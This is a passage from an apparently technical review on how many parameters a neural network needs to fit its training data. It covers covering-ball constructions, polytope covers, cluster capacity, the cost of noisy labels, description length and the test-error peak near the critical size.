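The most likely reason is that their images were much harder for such networks to learn. On digits, networks at the critical size classified over 90 per cent of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* classified only 50 to 53 per cent correctly, despite fitting nearly all the training images. A network that has not learned a general rule has to store many of its training samples individually, which is harder when the samples resemble each other. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it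 directly.

Input dimension probably adds to the effect. The 2018 hinge-loss runs near the transition used thousands of random points with 40 to 62 coordinates each. Noise images have up to 49,152 coordinates, and even a linear classifier can give them any labels as long as there are no more images than coordinates. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied the size of real images, but only for convolutional networks, so this explanation is also untested for fully connected networks.

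Extra classes made true labels harder to fit and random labels easier, which may have narrowed the gap between them. The number of first-layer weights can't explain the reversal by itself, because the network is the same for images and noise. Stopping runs too early would favour noise, because networks start to converge sooner on noise than on randomly labelled images, but no one has checked whether runs were stopped too early.

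Training the same networks in the same way on the compressed digits, but with random labels, would show how much of the threefold to sixfold reduction in parameters comes from the labels. None of these studies included that experiment.

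## Well-separated classes: when the required size can stop growing

Networks fit images more easily when the labels follow a rule, but the number of parameters they need could still keep growing with P. This number has an upper limit if the two classes occupy bounded regions of input space with a gap between them. A finite number of balls can then cover both regions, and if the balls are small compared with the gap, each contains samples of only one class. Once a network gives the right answer throughout these balls, it also fits any new samples, because they fall into the same balls. The smallest network that fits the data therefore eventually stops growing, although this may happen only at very large P.

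### Covering two classes with balls

In their 2024 paper, Dirksen and colleagues make this argument precise with what they call a mutual covering. Some samples of each class serve as centres of balls, and every sample has to lie in a ball centred on a sample of its own class. The radius of each ball may be at most a constant times a/√log(eR/a), where a is the distance from its centre to the nearest centre of the other class, and R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data. A ball can therefore be larger if its centre is farther from the other class. M⁻ and M⁺ are the numbers of balls for the negative and the positive class.

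A small example on a line shows how this works. To keep the numbers simple, let each radius be at most a third of the distance to the nearest opposing centre. The positive samples lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the negative samples lie between 1 and 8. Four balls cover them all, provided there are samples at the four centres:

| Class | Centre | Distance to nearest opposing centre | Radius | Covers |
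|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Negative | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 to 8 |

So M⁺ is 1 and M⁻ is 3, whether there are ten samples or ten million. If all balls had a radius of 0.5, the negative class would need seven. If that class stretched to 64 instead of 8, covering the rest would take three more balls of increasing size, or 56 more of radius 0.5.

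If the samples kept the same positions but had random labels, neighbours would often belong to opposite classes. Most balls could then hold only one or a few samples, so the number of balls would grow roughly in proportion to P.

### Building the network layer by layer

Dirksen and colleagues turn such data into a network with two hidden layers. Their theorem is about threshold units, which are either on or off. The algorithm works as follows:

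1. Each neuron in the first layer is a random flat boundary, with Gaussian weights and a bias drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, where λ is at least about R. The algorithm keeps adding neurons until, for every pair of a negative and a positive sample, at least one neuron is off for the negative sample and on for the positive one.
2. The algorithm picks a negative sample at random and gives it a neuron in the second layer. This neuron considers only the first-layer neurons that are off for the chosen sample, and counts how many of them are on for the current input. The count is zero for the chosen sample and at least 1 for every positive sample. The neuron fires if the count is below the smallest count of any positive sample.
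3. The algorithm crosses off every negative sample for which the new neuron fires. It then picks one of the remaining negative samples and repeats step 2 until none are left.
4. The output is negative if any second-layer neuron fires, and positive otherwise.

The count in step 2 is a rough measure of distance, because a random boundary is more likely to pass between two points that are far apart. If the nearest positive sample has a count of 40, a negative sample with a count of 12 is probably much closer to the chosen sample, and the neuron fires for it too. As the number of boundaries and the range of biases increase, the region where the neuron fires approaches a ball around the chosen sample that extends to the nearest positive sample. One neuron can therefore cover a whole ball of the mutual covering. If the first layer is wide enough, the second layer has at most M⁻ neurons with high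 probability.

### A size bound without the sample count

If the first layer has n neurons, it has n·d weights, where d is the number of input values per sample. The second layer has at most n·M⁻ weights, so the network has roughly n·(d + M⁻) parameters. Dirksen and colleagues prove how large n has to be, which gives a total of at most a constant times

R · (d + M⁻) · (log(2M⁻M⁺)/δ + ω)

Two of these symbols are new:

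- δ is a lower limit on the distance between any negative and any positive centre.
- ω describes how widely the samples spread within the balls. For each ball, take a random Gaussian vector g and find the largest value of |g·(x − c)| among the samples x in the ball, where c is its centre. Average this over many vectors g, square the average, and divide by the cube of the distance from c to the nearest opposing centre. ω is the largest result for any ball.

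The bound does not depend on the sample count P, either directly or through ω, because ω is at most about k/δ if the samples lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and k is at most d. The required size therefore stays bounded as P grows, provided the gap does not shrink toward zero and the number of balls stops increasing.

The bound grows in proportion to M⁻ but only logarithmically with M⁺, so calling the class with fewer balls negative gives a smaller bound. In the example on the line, swapping the class names leaves a single neuron in the second layer.

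The result also holds for classes with infinitely many points. A network of fixed size could not fit them if their labels were arbitrary, because its VC dimension is finite. In the worst case, every sample needs its own ball of radius zero, and the bound grows slightly faster than P, which is worse than the best bounds for arbitrary labels.

Dirksen and colleagues derive a similar bound for shift-invariant convolutional networks in their 2026 paper. With K filters in the first layer, G possible shifts and M balls for one of the classes, the network has at most about (d + M·G)·K parameters.

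### Tests on half-moons, digits and photographs

The required width levelled off at about 800,000 samples in a test on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interleaving half circles in the plane. Dirksen and colleagues kept drawing new points from the same distribution, and beyond that number the width of the second layer stayed constant too. The classes have no guaranteed gap, because the generator adds Gaussian noise to each point. But the half circles are ten standard deviations of this noise apart, so a point from one class would almost never reach the other.

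For pairs of MNIST digits, Dirksen and colleagues fixed the first layer at 5,000 neurons and recorded how many neurons the second layer needed as they added images. The number levelled off for 1 against 9, but it grew almost linearly for 1 against 8 and did not fully level off for most other pairs. The group suggests that MNIST may be too small to show the levelling off, which is plausible because it has only about 15,000 images of each pair and the two moons needed 800,000 samples. They also suggest that noise may make some classes overlap.

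Measured distances between images suggest that classes rarely overlap. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports distances between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and with duplicates and corrupted images removed. The distances ranged from 3.03 to 10.18 among 10,000 MNIST images and from 3.61 to 18.57 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also found clear gaps between classes in several image collections, except for a handful of very noisy images. However, the smallest distance can only shrink as more images are added, so these figures don't prove that a gap would remain with unlimited data.

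The algorithm produced large networks on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used one first layer for all classes and built a separate second layer to distinguish each class from the other nine. The combined second layer was very wide relative to the number of images, particularly for CIFAR-10. This is partly because the widths for the ten classes add up. Dirksen and colleagues also doubt that balls are the right shape for covering images.

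These sizes come from constructed networks, so they are only upper bounds, and the smallest network that fits the data may be far smaller. In the test on pairs of digits, the first layer alone had 5,000 × 784 = 3.9 million weights, while the trained network from the 2018 experiments fitted at least 31,000 digits with about 3,900 parameters. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trained network received only ten numbers per image and Dirksen and colleagues did not try to minimize the width of the first layer. Still, the covering bound is clearly too loose to predict N* for digits.

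*A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) notes that finding the smallest network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for closing this gap by search. The paper's construction produces a network that fits any training set that has no conflicting labels, but the network's size grows with the square of P unless heuristics remove some neurons.

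### When balls are the wrong shape

Dirksen and colleagues also constructed a worst case for their algorithm. The two classes lie on parallel lines that are closer together than neighbouring samples on the same line. A ball that contained two samples of one class would also reach the other class. The second layer therefore needs one neuron for every negative sample, although a straight boundary with three parameters separates the classes.

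The linear growth in this example would eventually stop. If the lines have a fixed length, adding enough samples brings neighbours on the same line closer to each other than the lines are to one another. Each ball can then hold several samples, and the number of balls levels off. The required size can therefore grow linearly over a wide range of P and still have a ceiling.

Shapes with flat faces work well for this example. In *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset*, Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024) cover the classes with convex polytopes, such as triangles or cubes. A network can recognize a polytope with one ReLU neuron per face. Each neuron outputs zero on the inner side of its face and a positive number on the outer side. Subtracting a large multiple of the sum of these outputs from 1 gives a positive result inside the polytope and a negative one a short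 distance outside it.

For more complicated regions, the network adds the results for some polytopes and subtracts the results for others. A hexagon with a pentagonal hole, for example, is a hexagon minus a pentagon. The network needs 11 neurons in the first layer, one for each side, and two in the second, one for each polygon. It has 60 parameters in total, however many data points there are. When Lee and colleagues trained a network of this shape with gradient descent, the boundaries of its first-layer neurons lined up with the sides of the two polygons.

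In d dimensions, the simplest bounded polytope is a simplex, which has d + 1 faces. *Explicit neural network classifiers for non-separable data* (2025) proves that if a simplex contains all of one class and none of the other, a ReLU network with d + 1 neurons in the first hidden layer and as few as two in the second can fit the data. With ten inputs and two outputs, the smallest such network has 151 parameters, regardless of the number of samples.

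Lee and colleagues also looked for polytopes in real images by training networks of this form and repeatedly removing neurons that were unnecessary for the boundary. On MNIST, a single polytope with four to eight faces was enough to separate any digit from the other nine. These are near-fits, because the group accepted 99.99 per cent accuracy, which allows seven errors in 70,000 images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
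|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the two hidden layers | 47 and 10 | 178 and 12 |
| Parameters, counting every possible weight | about 37,500 | about 549,000 |
| Images | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| Parameters per image | 0.5 | 9 |

The small number of faces is good evidence that the digits are arranged simply. Four faces, with 3,140 weights and biases in total, are enough to separate the zeros in a set of 70,000 images. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is much weaker. Each face has 3,072 weights, enough to fit many images individually, and the construction with 2P + d parameters, about 123,000 here, could fit arbitrary labels on the same images. Lee and colleagues did not test how the number of faces changes with P, and they leave open whether smaller covers exist.

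### How many clusters a linear classifier can separate

For a single neuron, theorists can calculate the actual threshold for clustered data instead of an upper bound. Suppose the samples form K clusters, and a coin flip for each cluster decides the label of all its samples. If each cluster is a single point, this is Cover's problem, and the neuron needs half a weight per cluster.

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extends this to clusters that contain infinitely many points and vary in D directions. Such clusters need the most weights when they extend without limit in all D directions. The boundary then has to run parallel to all of these directions, which uses D of the neuron's N weights for each cluster. The remaining N − KD weights have to separate the K centres. By Cover's result, they can do this for random labels up to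 K = 2(N − KD), which gives N = K·(½ + D). Clusters of finite size need between K/2 and K·(½ + D) weights, no matter how many samples they contain.

Where a cluster falls in this range depends on its radius r, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. If the clusters are balls with more than about five dimensions, the number of weights per cluster is approximately

N/K ≈ (1 + κ²)·Φ(κ) + κ·φ(κ), with κ = r√D/√(1 + r²)

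Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. For clusters with 25 dimensions, this gives:

| Relative radius r | Weights per cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 13.5 |
| Unlimited | 25.5 |

The number of parameters needed starts to rise steeply when r is around 1/√D, which is 0.2 here. A cluster with many dimensions therefore has to be very compact to need only slightly more parameters than a single point.

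Directions in which a cluster varies little add little to its effective dimension. Chung and colleagues describe a 200-dimensional ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When this ellipsoid is small, it behaves like a ball with about 14 dimensions.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, calculate the cost of adding samples to a cluster one at a time. They extend Cover's counting argument to clusters of k points. Their result for large N can be written as

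N/K ≈ ½ + (1 − Ψ₂) + (1 − Ψ₃) + … + (1 − Ψₖ)

Ψ₂ is the probability that a random boundary through the origin leaves the first two points on the same side. Ψ₃ is the probability that a boundary that does this also leaves the third point on that side, and so on. The first point requires half a weight, and each further point requires a fraction of a weight equal to the probability that a boundary would separate it from the others.

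For two points, this probability is the angle between them, as seen from the origin, divided by 180 degrees. A second point 18 degrees from the first adds a tenth of a weight to the required size. At 90 degrees, it adds half a weight, as much as an unrelated sample with its own random label. Rotondo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on pairs and triplets of points, and the results agreed very closely with their theory.

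New samples therefore require little increase in N if they fall into existing clusters, and N levels off if the number of clusters is fixed. If new samples keep forming new clusters with random labels, N grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Both calculations assume that the clusters have random positions and orientations, but *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) shows that correlations between clusters change the capacity. The results also apply only to a single neuron, which has one weight per input, so they don't predict N* for a network with hidden layers.

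### What intrinsic dimension adds

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its samples vary locally. It can be far smaller than the number of input values. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates it at 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. Estimates depend heavily on the method and the resolution. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates it for MNIST at about 97 at full resolution and about 30 at 12 by 12 pixels.

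Intrinsic dimension has a strong effect on the number of balls in a covering. On MNIST, the smallest distance between classes is about 3 and the largest is about 10. As a rough illustration, consider filling a k-dimensional ball of radius 5 with smaller balls of radius 1.5. By volume, this takes at least (5/1.5)^k of them:

- 11 for two dimensions
- about 170,000 for ten dimensions
- about 40 trillion for 26 dimensions

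If digits filled such a region in ten or more dimensions, 70,000 images would be far too few for the number of balls to level off. Real digits probably occupy only a small part of the region, so the true number of balls may be much lower. Still, the illustration suggests why a ceiling could exist even if no experiment on MNIST could reach it.

Low dimension also reduces the required size in other ways. In the bound of Dirksen and colleagues, ω falls in proportion to k, so the first layer can be narrower. Lee and colleagues prove a similar effect for a class made of simple flat pieces, such as line segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. In 100-dimensional space, their bound for 50 pieces is about 410 first-layer neurons if the pieces are two-dimensional and about 1,590 if they are 20-dimensional.

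None of this helps if the labels of individual samples are random. In the 2018 experiments, the dimension of the random points had little effect on N*. For a linear classifier, low dimension can even make random labels harder to fit, as Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. If images with 784 pixels all lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace through the origin, the classifier can typically fit random labels on only about 20 of them, compared with 1,568 for points in general position. If the images instead lie on a curve that bends through all 784 directions, the limit is 1,568 again, even though the curve has only one intrinsic dimension.

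## A rule with exceptions: how noise brings back linear growth

When every label follows a rule, the size a network needs can stop growing as samples are added. Real datasets contain some labels that break the rule, such as mistakes by the people who labelled the images, and a network has to store these exceptions separately. If exceptions make up a fixed share of the samples, the required size again grows in proportion to P, though with a smaller slope than for random labels. If they become rarer as the network learns from more data, the required size can grow more slowly than P.

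### Labels that follow the rule exactly

Suppose a network with 500 parameters produces all the labels. Theorists call this the realizable case. A copy of that network fits any number of samples, so fitting the data never requires more than 500 parameters. The measured critical size N* can still be above 500, because training may not find the copy.

Random errors in the labels add a cost for every sample. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define the complexity of a dataset as the smallest possible sum of two lengths in bits. One is the length of a program that turns an input into probabilities for its label. The other is the length of a message that then specifies the actual labels. For a large number of independent samples, they prove that the sum is

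complexity = K + P·H

Here K is the length of the program for the true probabilities. H is the label entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about a label when the input is known. Without noise, H is zero and the complexity stays at K. With two classes and labels assigned by coin flip, H is 1. If noise flips 1 per cent of the labels, H is 0.08.

According to Achille and colleagues, each bit added to the program at first shortens the message by many bits, because it captures structure that the samples share. Once the program has captured all of this structure, each additional bit shortens the message by only one bit, because the program is just storing leftover labels. With random labels, this second phase starts immediately.

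These are program lengths. Whether a network's parameter count also grows linearly with slope H depends on how efficiently the network stores exceptions.

### A linear classifier with a rule and random labels

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated the slope for a linear classifier. Each input x has N independent Gaussian coordinates, and the classifier has one weight for each. With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of w*·x, where w* is a fixed "teacher" vector. With probability ε, the label is chosen at random, with both signs equally likely. Half of these random labels match the teacher's by chance, so the share of labels that disagree with the teacher is ε/2. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random.

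If ε is zero, w* itself fits any number of samples. If ε is above zero, there is a sharp threshold. For large N and P, a classifier trained with the hinge loss can fit every label up to α samples per weight, where α solves

1 = α · [½ − ((1−ε)/π) · arctan(α(1−ε)/π)]

When all labels are random, the arctan term disappears and α is 2, which is Cover's capacity. Solving the equation numerically for smaller shares gives:

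| Share of random labels ε | Samples per weight α | Label entropy (bits per sample) | Weights per flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.29 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 0.045 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 0.0062 | 107 |

For small ε, α is large, and arctan(z) is close to π/2 − 1/z + 1/(3z³). The equation then becomes

1 ≈ 1 + εα/2 − π²/(3α²)

The ones cancel, which leaves α³ ≈ 2π²/(3ε), so the number of samples per weight, α, diverges as ε^(−1/3) as ε approaches zero. Cutting the share of random labels a thousandfold, from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, therefore raises α about tenfold, from 18.6 to about 187.

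The number of weights needed grows linearly with the number of samples P for any fixed fraction ε of random labels, because α depends only on ε. With 1 per cent random labels, fitting a million samples takes about 117,000 weights, and fitting two million takes about 234,000. In this model, adding weights also adds coordinates to the inputs and to the rule, so the result isn't directly comparable to widening a network on a fixed set of images.

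Between the first and last rows of the table, the label entropy falls by a factor of about 160, but the slope, the number of weights per sample, falls by a factor of only 9. This is probably because a flat boundary cannot cut out a single point. Putting an exception on the correct side requires moving the whole boundary, which disturbs the fit to the samples that follow the rule.

The threshold also depends on the loss. With the square loss, it is one sample per weight whether 1 per cent or all of the labels are random. Reaching zero square loss requires outputs of exactly +1 or −1, but the rule determines only the sign of w*·x, so w* doesn't fit even the samples that follow the rule.

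### Deep networks can store exceptions more cheaply

A network with hidden layers can treat individual samples differently from their neighbours, so its slope can be much closer to the label entropy. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove this for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose neurons are either on or off. Their network has three parts:

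1. A copy of the teacher network computes the label that follows from the rule.
2. A second network, 14 layers deep, runs alongside it and outputs 1 for every sample with a flipped label and 0 for every other sample.
3. Two more layers combine the results and reverse the teacher's answer wherever the second network outputs 1.

The second network stores a short string of bits, called a seed, instead of a separate entry for each exception. It uses the seed to compute a much longer table of zeros and ones. Harel and colleagues show that at least one seed gives a table with the right entry for every sample.

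To leading order, the whole network needs P·H more weights than the teacher. If noise flips 1 per cent of the labels, fitting a million samples takes about 81,000 more weights than the teacher has, and fitting two million takes about 162,000 more. The remaining terms grow roughly as P^(3/4) times powers of log P, so they could still be large at practical sample counts.

No network with the same kind of weights can do much better, because the positions of the flipped labels contain about P·H bits of information. With b bits per parameter, storing them takes at least about P·H/b parameters, so the number of parameters needed still grows linearly with P for any fixed b.

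The same count gives a rough estimate for trained networks. The networks in the 2018 experiments stored just under 3 bits per parameter when fitting random points. If they stored exceptions as efficiently, flipping 1 per cent of the labels would add about 0.03 parameters per sample, a twelfth of the 0.35 needed for random data. But trained networks may store exceptions less efficiently, as the linear classifier does.

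### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues also tested whether one network can learn a rule and store exceptions to it. They used 6,144 images from CIFAR-10, with cats labelled +1 and dogs −1. The set also included 1,228 automobiles labelled +1 or −1 at random. Each network had about 2.7 million parameters. After training a network, the group froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer, penalising large weights with different strengths. For each penalty strength, they measured errors on the automobiles and on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

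In a two-layer convolutional network with random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the fewest errors on new cats and dogs also made the network get a substantial share of the automobile labels wrong. Training the features reduced this tradeoff. It disappeared in a four-layer network, which got every automobile label right even with the penalty that gave the fewest errors on new animals.

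The last layer of the four-layer network had only 433 weights, far fewer than the 1,228 random labels. The same number of untrained features could not fit those labels, so training must have arranged the earlier layers to let a simple final layer separate the exceptions.

This experiment doesn't measure how many parameters an exception requires, because the networks had about 450 parameters per image and were far above the critical size. The exceptions also all belonged to one easily recognized category. Labelling mistakes can occur anywhere in a dataset, which may make them harder to store.

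### When exceptions become rarer

Even without noise, a network that has seen few samples gets many new ones wrong. Suppose the rule it has learned from the earlier samples misclassifies the p-th sample with probability c·p^(−β), where c and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of exceptions among P samples:

c·1^(−β) + c·2^(−β) + … + c·P^(−β) ≈ c·P^(1−β)/(1−β)

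With c = 1 and β = ½, this is 2√P, or 200 exceptions at 10,000 samples and 2,000 at a million. If each exception takes a fixed number of parameters to fit, the network needs a fixed number of parameters for the rule plus a number that grows as √P for the exceptions.

Each of the possible shapes of the curve for handwritten digits corresponds to a different way for the error rate to fall:

- If it falls as p^(−β) with β below 1, N* grows more slowly than P but has no ceiling.
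- If it falls as 1/p, N* grows as log P.
- If it falls faster than 1/p, the total number of exceptions stays finite and N* levels off.
- If it stops falling at some positive value, N* eventually grows in proportion to P.

This is only a heuristic. One weakness is that a sample the network got wrong at first may fit the rule it learns later. This happens in the Rules-and-Facts model without noise, where, according to Farné and colleagues, even the best possible learner misclassifies the p-th sample with probability about 0.44·N/p. With N = 100 weights, it makes about 300 mistakes between the thousandth and the millionth sample. Yet the teacher's 100 weights fit all million samples, so none of these mistakes requires an extra parameter.

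We can partly avoid this problem by counting only the samples the final rule would get wrong. If a rule learned from P samples has an error rate of c·P^(−β), the count is about c·P^(1−β). This grows at the same rate as the earlier figure, but is half as large when β is ½.

The other weakness is the assumption that the number of parameters needed per exception is fixed. Specifying which 200 of 10,000 samples are exceptions takes about 7 bits per exception, but specifying which 2,000 of a million takes about 10. For the linear classifier, the number of weights needed per flipped label rose from 1 to 107 as flipped labels became rarer.

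In deep networks, the number of parameters needed per exception also depends on the network's shape. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) takes a network that computes a rule and adds a part that corrects m wrong outputs, using a narrow spike at each of the m samples. In a network with D layers, each layer handles about m/D of the samples, so the added part is about m/D neurons wide. If the depth grows in proportion to m, this width stays constant, and each exception requires a fixed number of parameters. If the depth is fixed, the number of possible weights in the added part grows as m², so the number per exception rises. This is a construction for a proof, and trained networks may store exceptions differently.

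### Measuring exceptions as code length

A method from data compression replaces the count of mistakes with a number of bits. In the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, apply to neural networks, a sender transmits the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the images. The procedure works like this:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels without compression.
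2. Both sides train the same network on these labels in exactly the same way.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block of labels. A label to which the network gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, which is 0.01 bits for q = 0.99 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.
4. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until the receiver has every label.

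A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the code length and a confident mistake adds several bits, so the total is a weighted count of exceptions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that these per-sample losses are in effect test losses, because the network predicts each sample before training on it. If the loss on the p-th sample falls as p^(−β), the code length for P samples grows as P^(1−β), as does the number of exceptions.

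Blier and Ollivier calculated the code length for two image datasets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Bits without any prediction | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Bits with the prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Bits per label with the prequential code | 0.07 | 0.91 |

MNIST labels therefore take about 49 times fewer bits than random labels, and CIFAR-10 labels take about 3.7 times fewer. This is consistent with the finding that MNIST is easier to fit than CIFAR-10.

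The code length does not bound N*, because the receiver reconstructs the labels by repeatedly training a network that can be as large as needed, whereas a network at the critical size must store everything in its weights. Sending the weights of a trained MNIST network as 32-bit numbers would take more than 8.6 million bits.

The code length helps separate the rule from the noise. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) plots the loss against the number of samples, P, and splits the area under the curve at the level where the curve flattens out. The area above that level estimates the description length of the final model. The area below it is the final loss multiplied by P, so persistent noise adds a part that grows linearly with P.

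*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses a similar estimate but says it is not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a related result, that prequential regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. Regret is the number of bits the code uses beyond what a reference model, known in advance, would need. The theorem measures description length relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, so it doesn't give a number of parameters either.

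### Mislabelled images and the return of linear growth

Image datasets contain wrong labels, so the error rate cannot keep falling towards zero unless the mistakes follow a pattern. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. The checks confirmed errors in 0.15 per cent of the test labels in MNIST, 0.54 per cent in CIFAR-10 and about 5.8 per cent in ImageNet. These are lower estimates, because people checked only the flagged images. Training sets may have different error rates.

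Linear growth should return when mislabelled samples outnumber the exceptions that come from an incompletely learned rule. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the other exceptions follow the 2√P curve, the two counts are equal when e·P = 2√P, or P = 4/e². This gives about 1.8 million samples for MNIST and 137,000 for CIFAR-10, both more than the datasets contain.

For ImageNet, the formula predicts that linear growth returns at only about 1,200 images. This is far too low, since no network learns to distinguish 1,000 categories from 1,200 images. The values c = 1 and β = ½ are illustrative and don't come from a measured learning curve. A harder task has a larger c, and the number of images at which linear growth returns increases in proportion to c².

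Label errors probably had little effect on the 2018 measurements. At an error rate of 0.15 per cent, MNIST's 70,000 images would include about 105 wrong labels. The network with 3,900 parameters left about 1,950 images unsatisfied when it was slightly too small. Even if these included every mislabelled image, only about one in 19 would have a wrong label. Some errors also disappear when digits are labelled only as even or odd, because confusing a 3 with a 5 doesn't change the class.

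Only unpredictable labeling errors add to the label entropy, and so to the linear part. If people regularly mislabel one kind of image in the same way, a network can learn the mistake as part of the rule.

### When training stops fitting the noise

All these estimates assume that a large enough network eventually fits the noise, but for some data and training procedures it does not, even when suitable weights exist. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove this in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* for labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. Their network has one hidden layer and no biases, and they train it by gradient flow on the square loss from very small starting weights.

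If the inputs have d coordinates and P is above a threshold of order d³·log d, then with high probability training ends very close to the ordinary least-squares fit, so the network fits the linear trend but not the noise. The threshold does not depend on the network's width, so above it, widening the network does not help it fit the noise, and N* does not exist for this procedure.

The cause lies in the early phase of training, when the weights are so small that the neurons change direction much faster than they grow. They turn towards directions that depend on how the labels correlate with the inputs. There can be many such directions when samples are few, and the neurons remain diverse, but with many samples the noise averages out and only two opposite directions remain, both given by the linear rule. Neurons that point the same way then act as one, so a network with thousands of neurons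 behaves like a network with two.

Boursier and Flammarion confirmed this in an experiment with five input coordinates and 10,000 hidden neurons. The network fitted small training sets completely but stopped doing so at about 3,000 samples, although it had 60,000 parameters, or 20 per sample. With 5,000 samples, 91 per cent of its neurons pointed almost exactly along the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with only 31 per cent with 500 samples. Beyond about 3,000 samples, the trained network's error on new data was close to the noise level.

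Longer training would not help, because training has already converged, unlike in the short runs of the 2018 experiments. Smaller steps don't help either. Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with the ADAM optimizer and with a smooth activation function.

The proof relies on special assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, although the experiment did not need them. More importantly, the result covers only regression, where the network has to match noisy values exactly. Boursier and Flammarion note that networks fit all their training data much more often in classification. In the 2018 experiments, wide enough networks fitted all the random labels for up to 60,000 points, so any such threshold for those networks would have to be higher.

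## What the critical size says about generalization

The critical size N* is the smallest at which a network can fit its training data, but it is usually a poor choice. If training runs to the end without regularization, errors on new data tend to peak at N* and fall again in larger networks. A low N* often indicates that the labels follow a rule the network can learn, but the smallest network that fits the data may still apply that rule badly to new samples.

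### Why N = P is the wrong boundary

A network is over-parametrized for a dataset if it has more parameters than it needs to fit that dataset. The usual rule of thumb is that it needs as many parameters as there are training samples (N = P), which is correct for linear regression but can be far off for other networks. For example, a network with 10,000 parameters is too small to fit 50,000 random points, because the critical size N* is about 17,500. The same network is larger than necessary for 50,000 compressed digits, because N* is then at most about 6,300 if it grows no faster than P. Under the rule N = P, the network would be too small in both cases.

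More refined measures of capacity have the same problem. The VC dimension depends only on the network, and Rademacher complexity measures how well a type of network can match random labels. Neither takes the true labels or the training procedure into account. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that neither measure can locate the boundary, because the boundary moved when they changed the labels or the training in their experiments.

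### The peak in test error

Spigler and colleagues measured how test error changes across this boundary. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 compressed digits, again labelled as even or odd, and varied the width from 1 to 3,000 neurons. As N grew, the test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at about N*, and then fell slowly up to the largest width. Networks with two hidden layers showed the same pattern.

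The peak came at a different number of parameters N for each sample count P. When the group divided N by the critical size N*(P), the three peaks lined up. Dividing N by P would not line them up if N* grows more slowly than P, as it seemed to for digits.

The group also recorded the lowest test error each network reached during training. This curve has no peak, so stopping early helps most near N* and makes little difference in much smaller or much larger networks. The comparison shows the best that early stopping could achieve, because it uses the test error itself to choose when to stop.

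Not every model improves again beyond the peak. Spigler and colleagues note that test error eventually increases with N for the perceptron, a network without hidden layers.

### Why outputs become very large near N*

In *Scaling description of generalization*, Geiger and colleagues trace the peak to the size of the network's outputs. Their argument concerns the hinge loss, which requires every sample to clear a fixed margin ε:

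1. Suppose the typical size of the output is held at λ. What matters is then the relative margin, ε/λ.
2. A larger relative margin is harder to achieve and takes more parameters. For small relative margins, the required number is about N* + B·ε/λ, where B is a constant.
3. A network with N parameters, slightly more than N*, can therefore achieve a relative margin of only (N − N*)/B.
4. To clear the actual margin ε, it has to increase its outputs until λ = B·ε/(N − N*).

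Near the threshold, a network with 100 spare parameters needs outputs ten times as large as one with 1,000. Step 2 assumes that the required size changes smoothly with the margin. This is known for the perceptron but has not been proved for deep networks, though the measured outputs support the resulting law.

Near N*, the network fits its training samples with a very small margin relative to its typical output, so its decision boundary depends heavily on the random starting weights. Large outputs don't cause errors by themselves, since multiplying f(x) by ten leaves its sign unchanged. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks of each size from different starting weights and found that their outputs disagreed most near N*. When they averaged the 20 outputs, the test error barely changed with network size above N*, so most of the improvement in wider networks comes from reducing this random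 variation.

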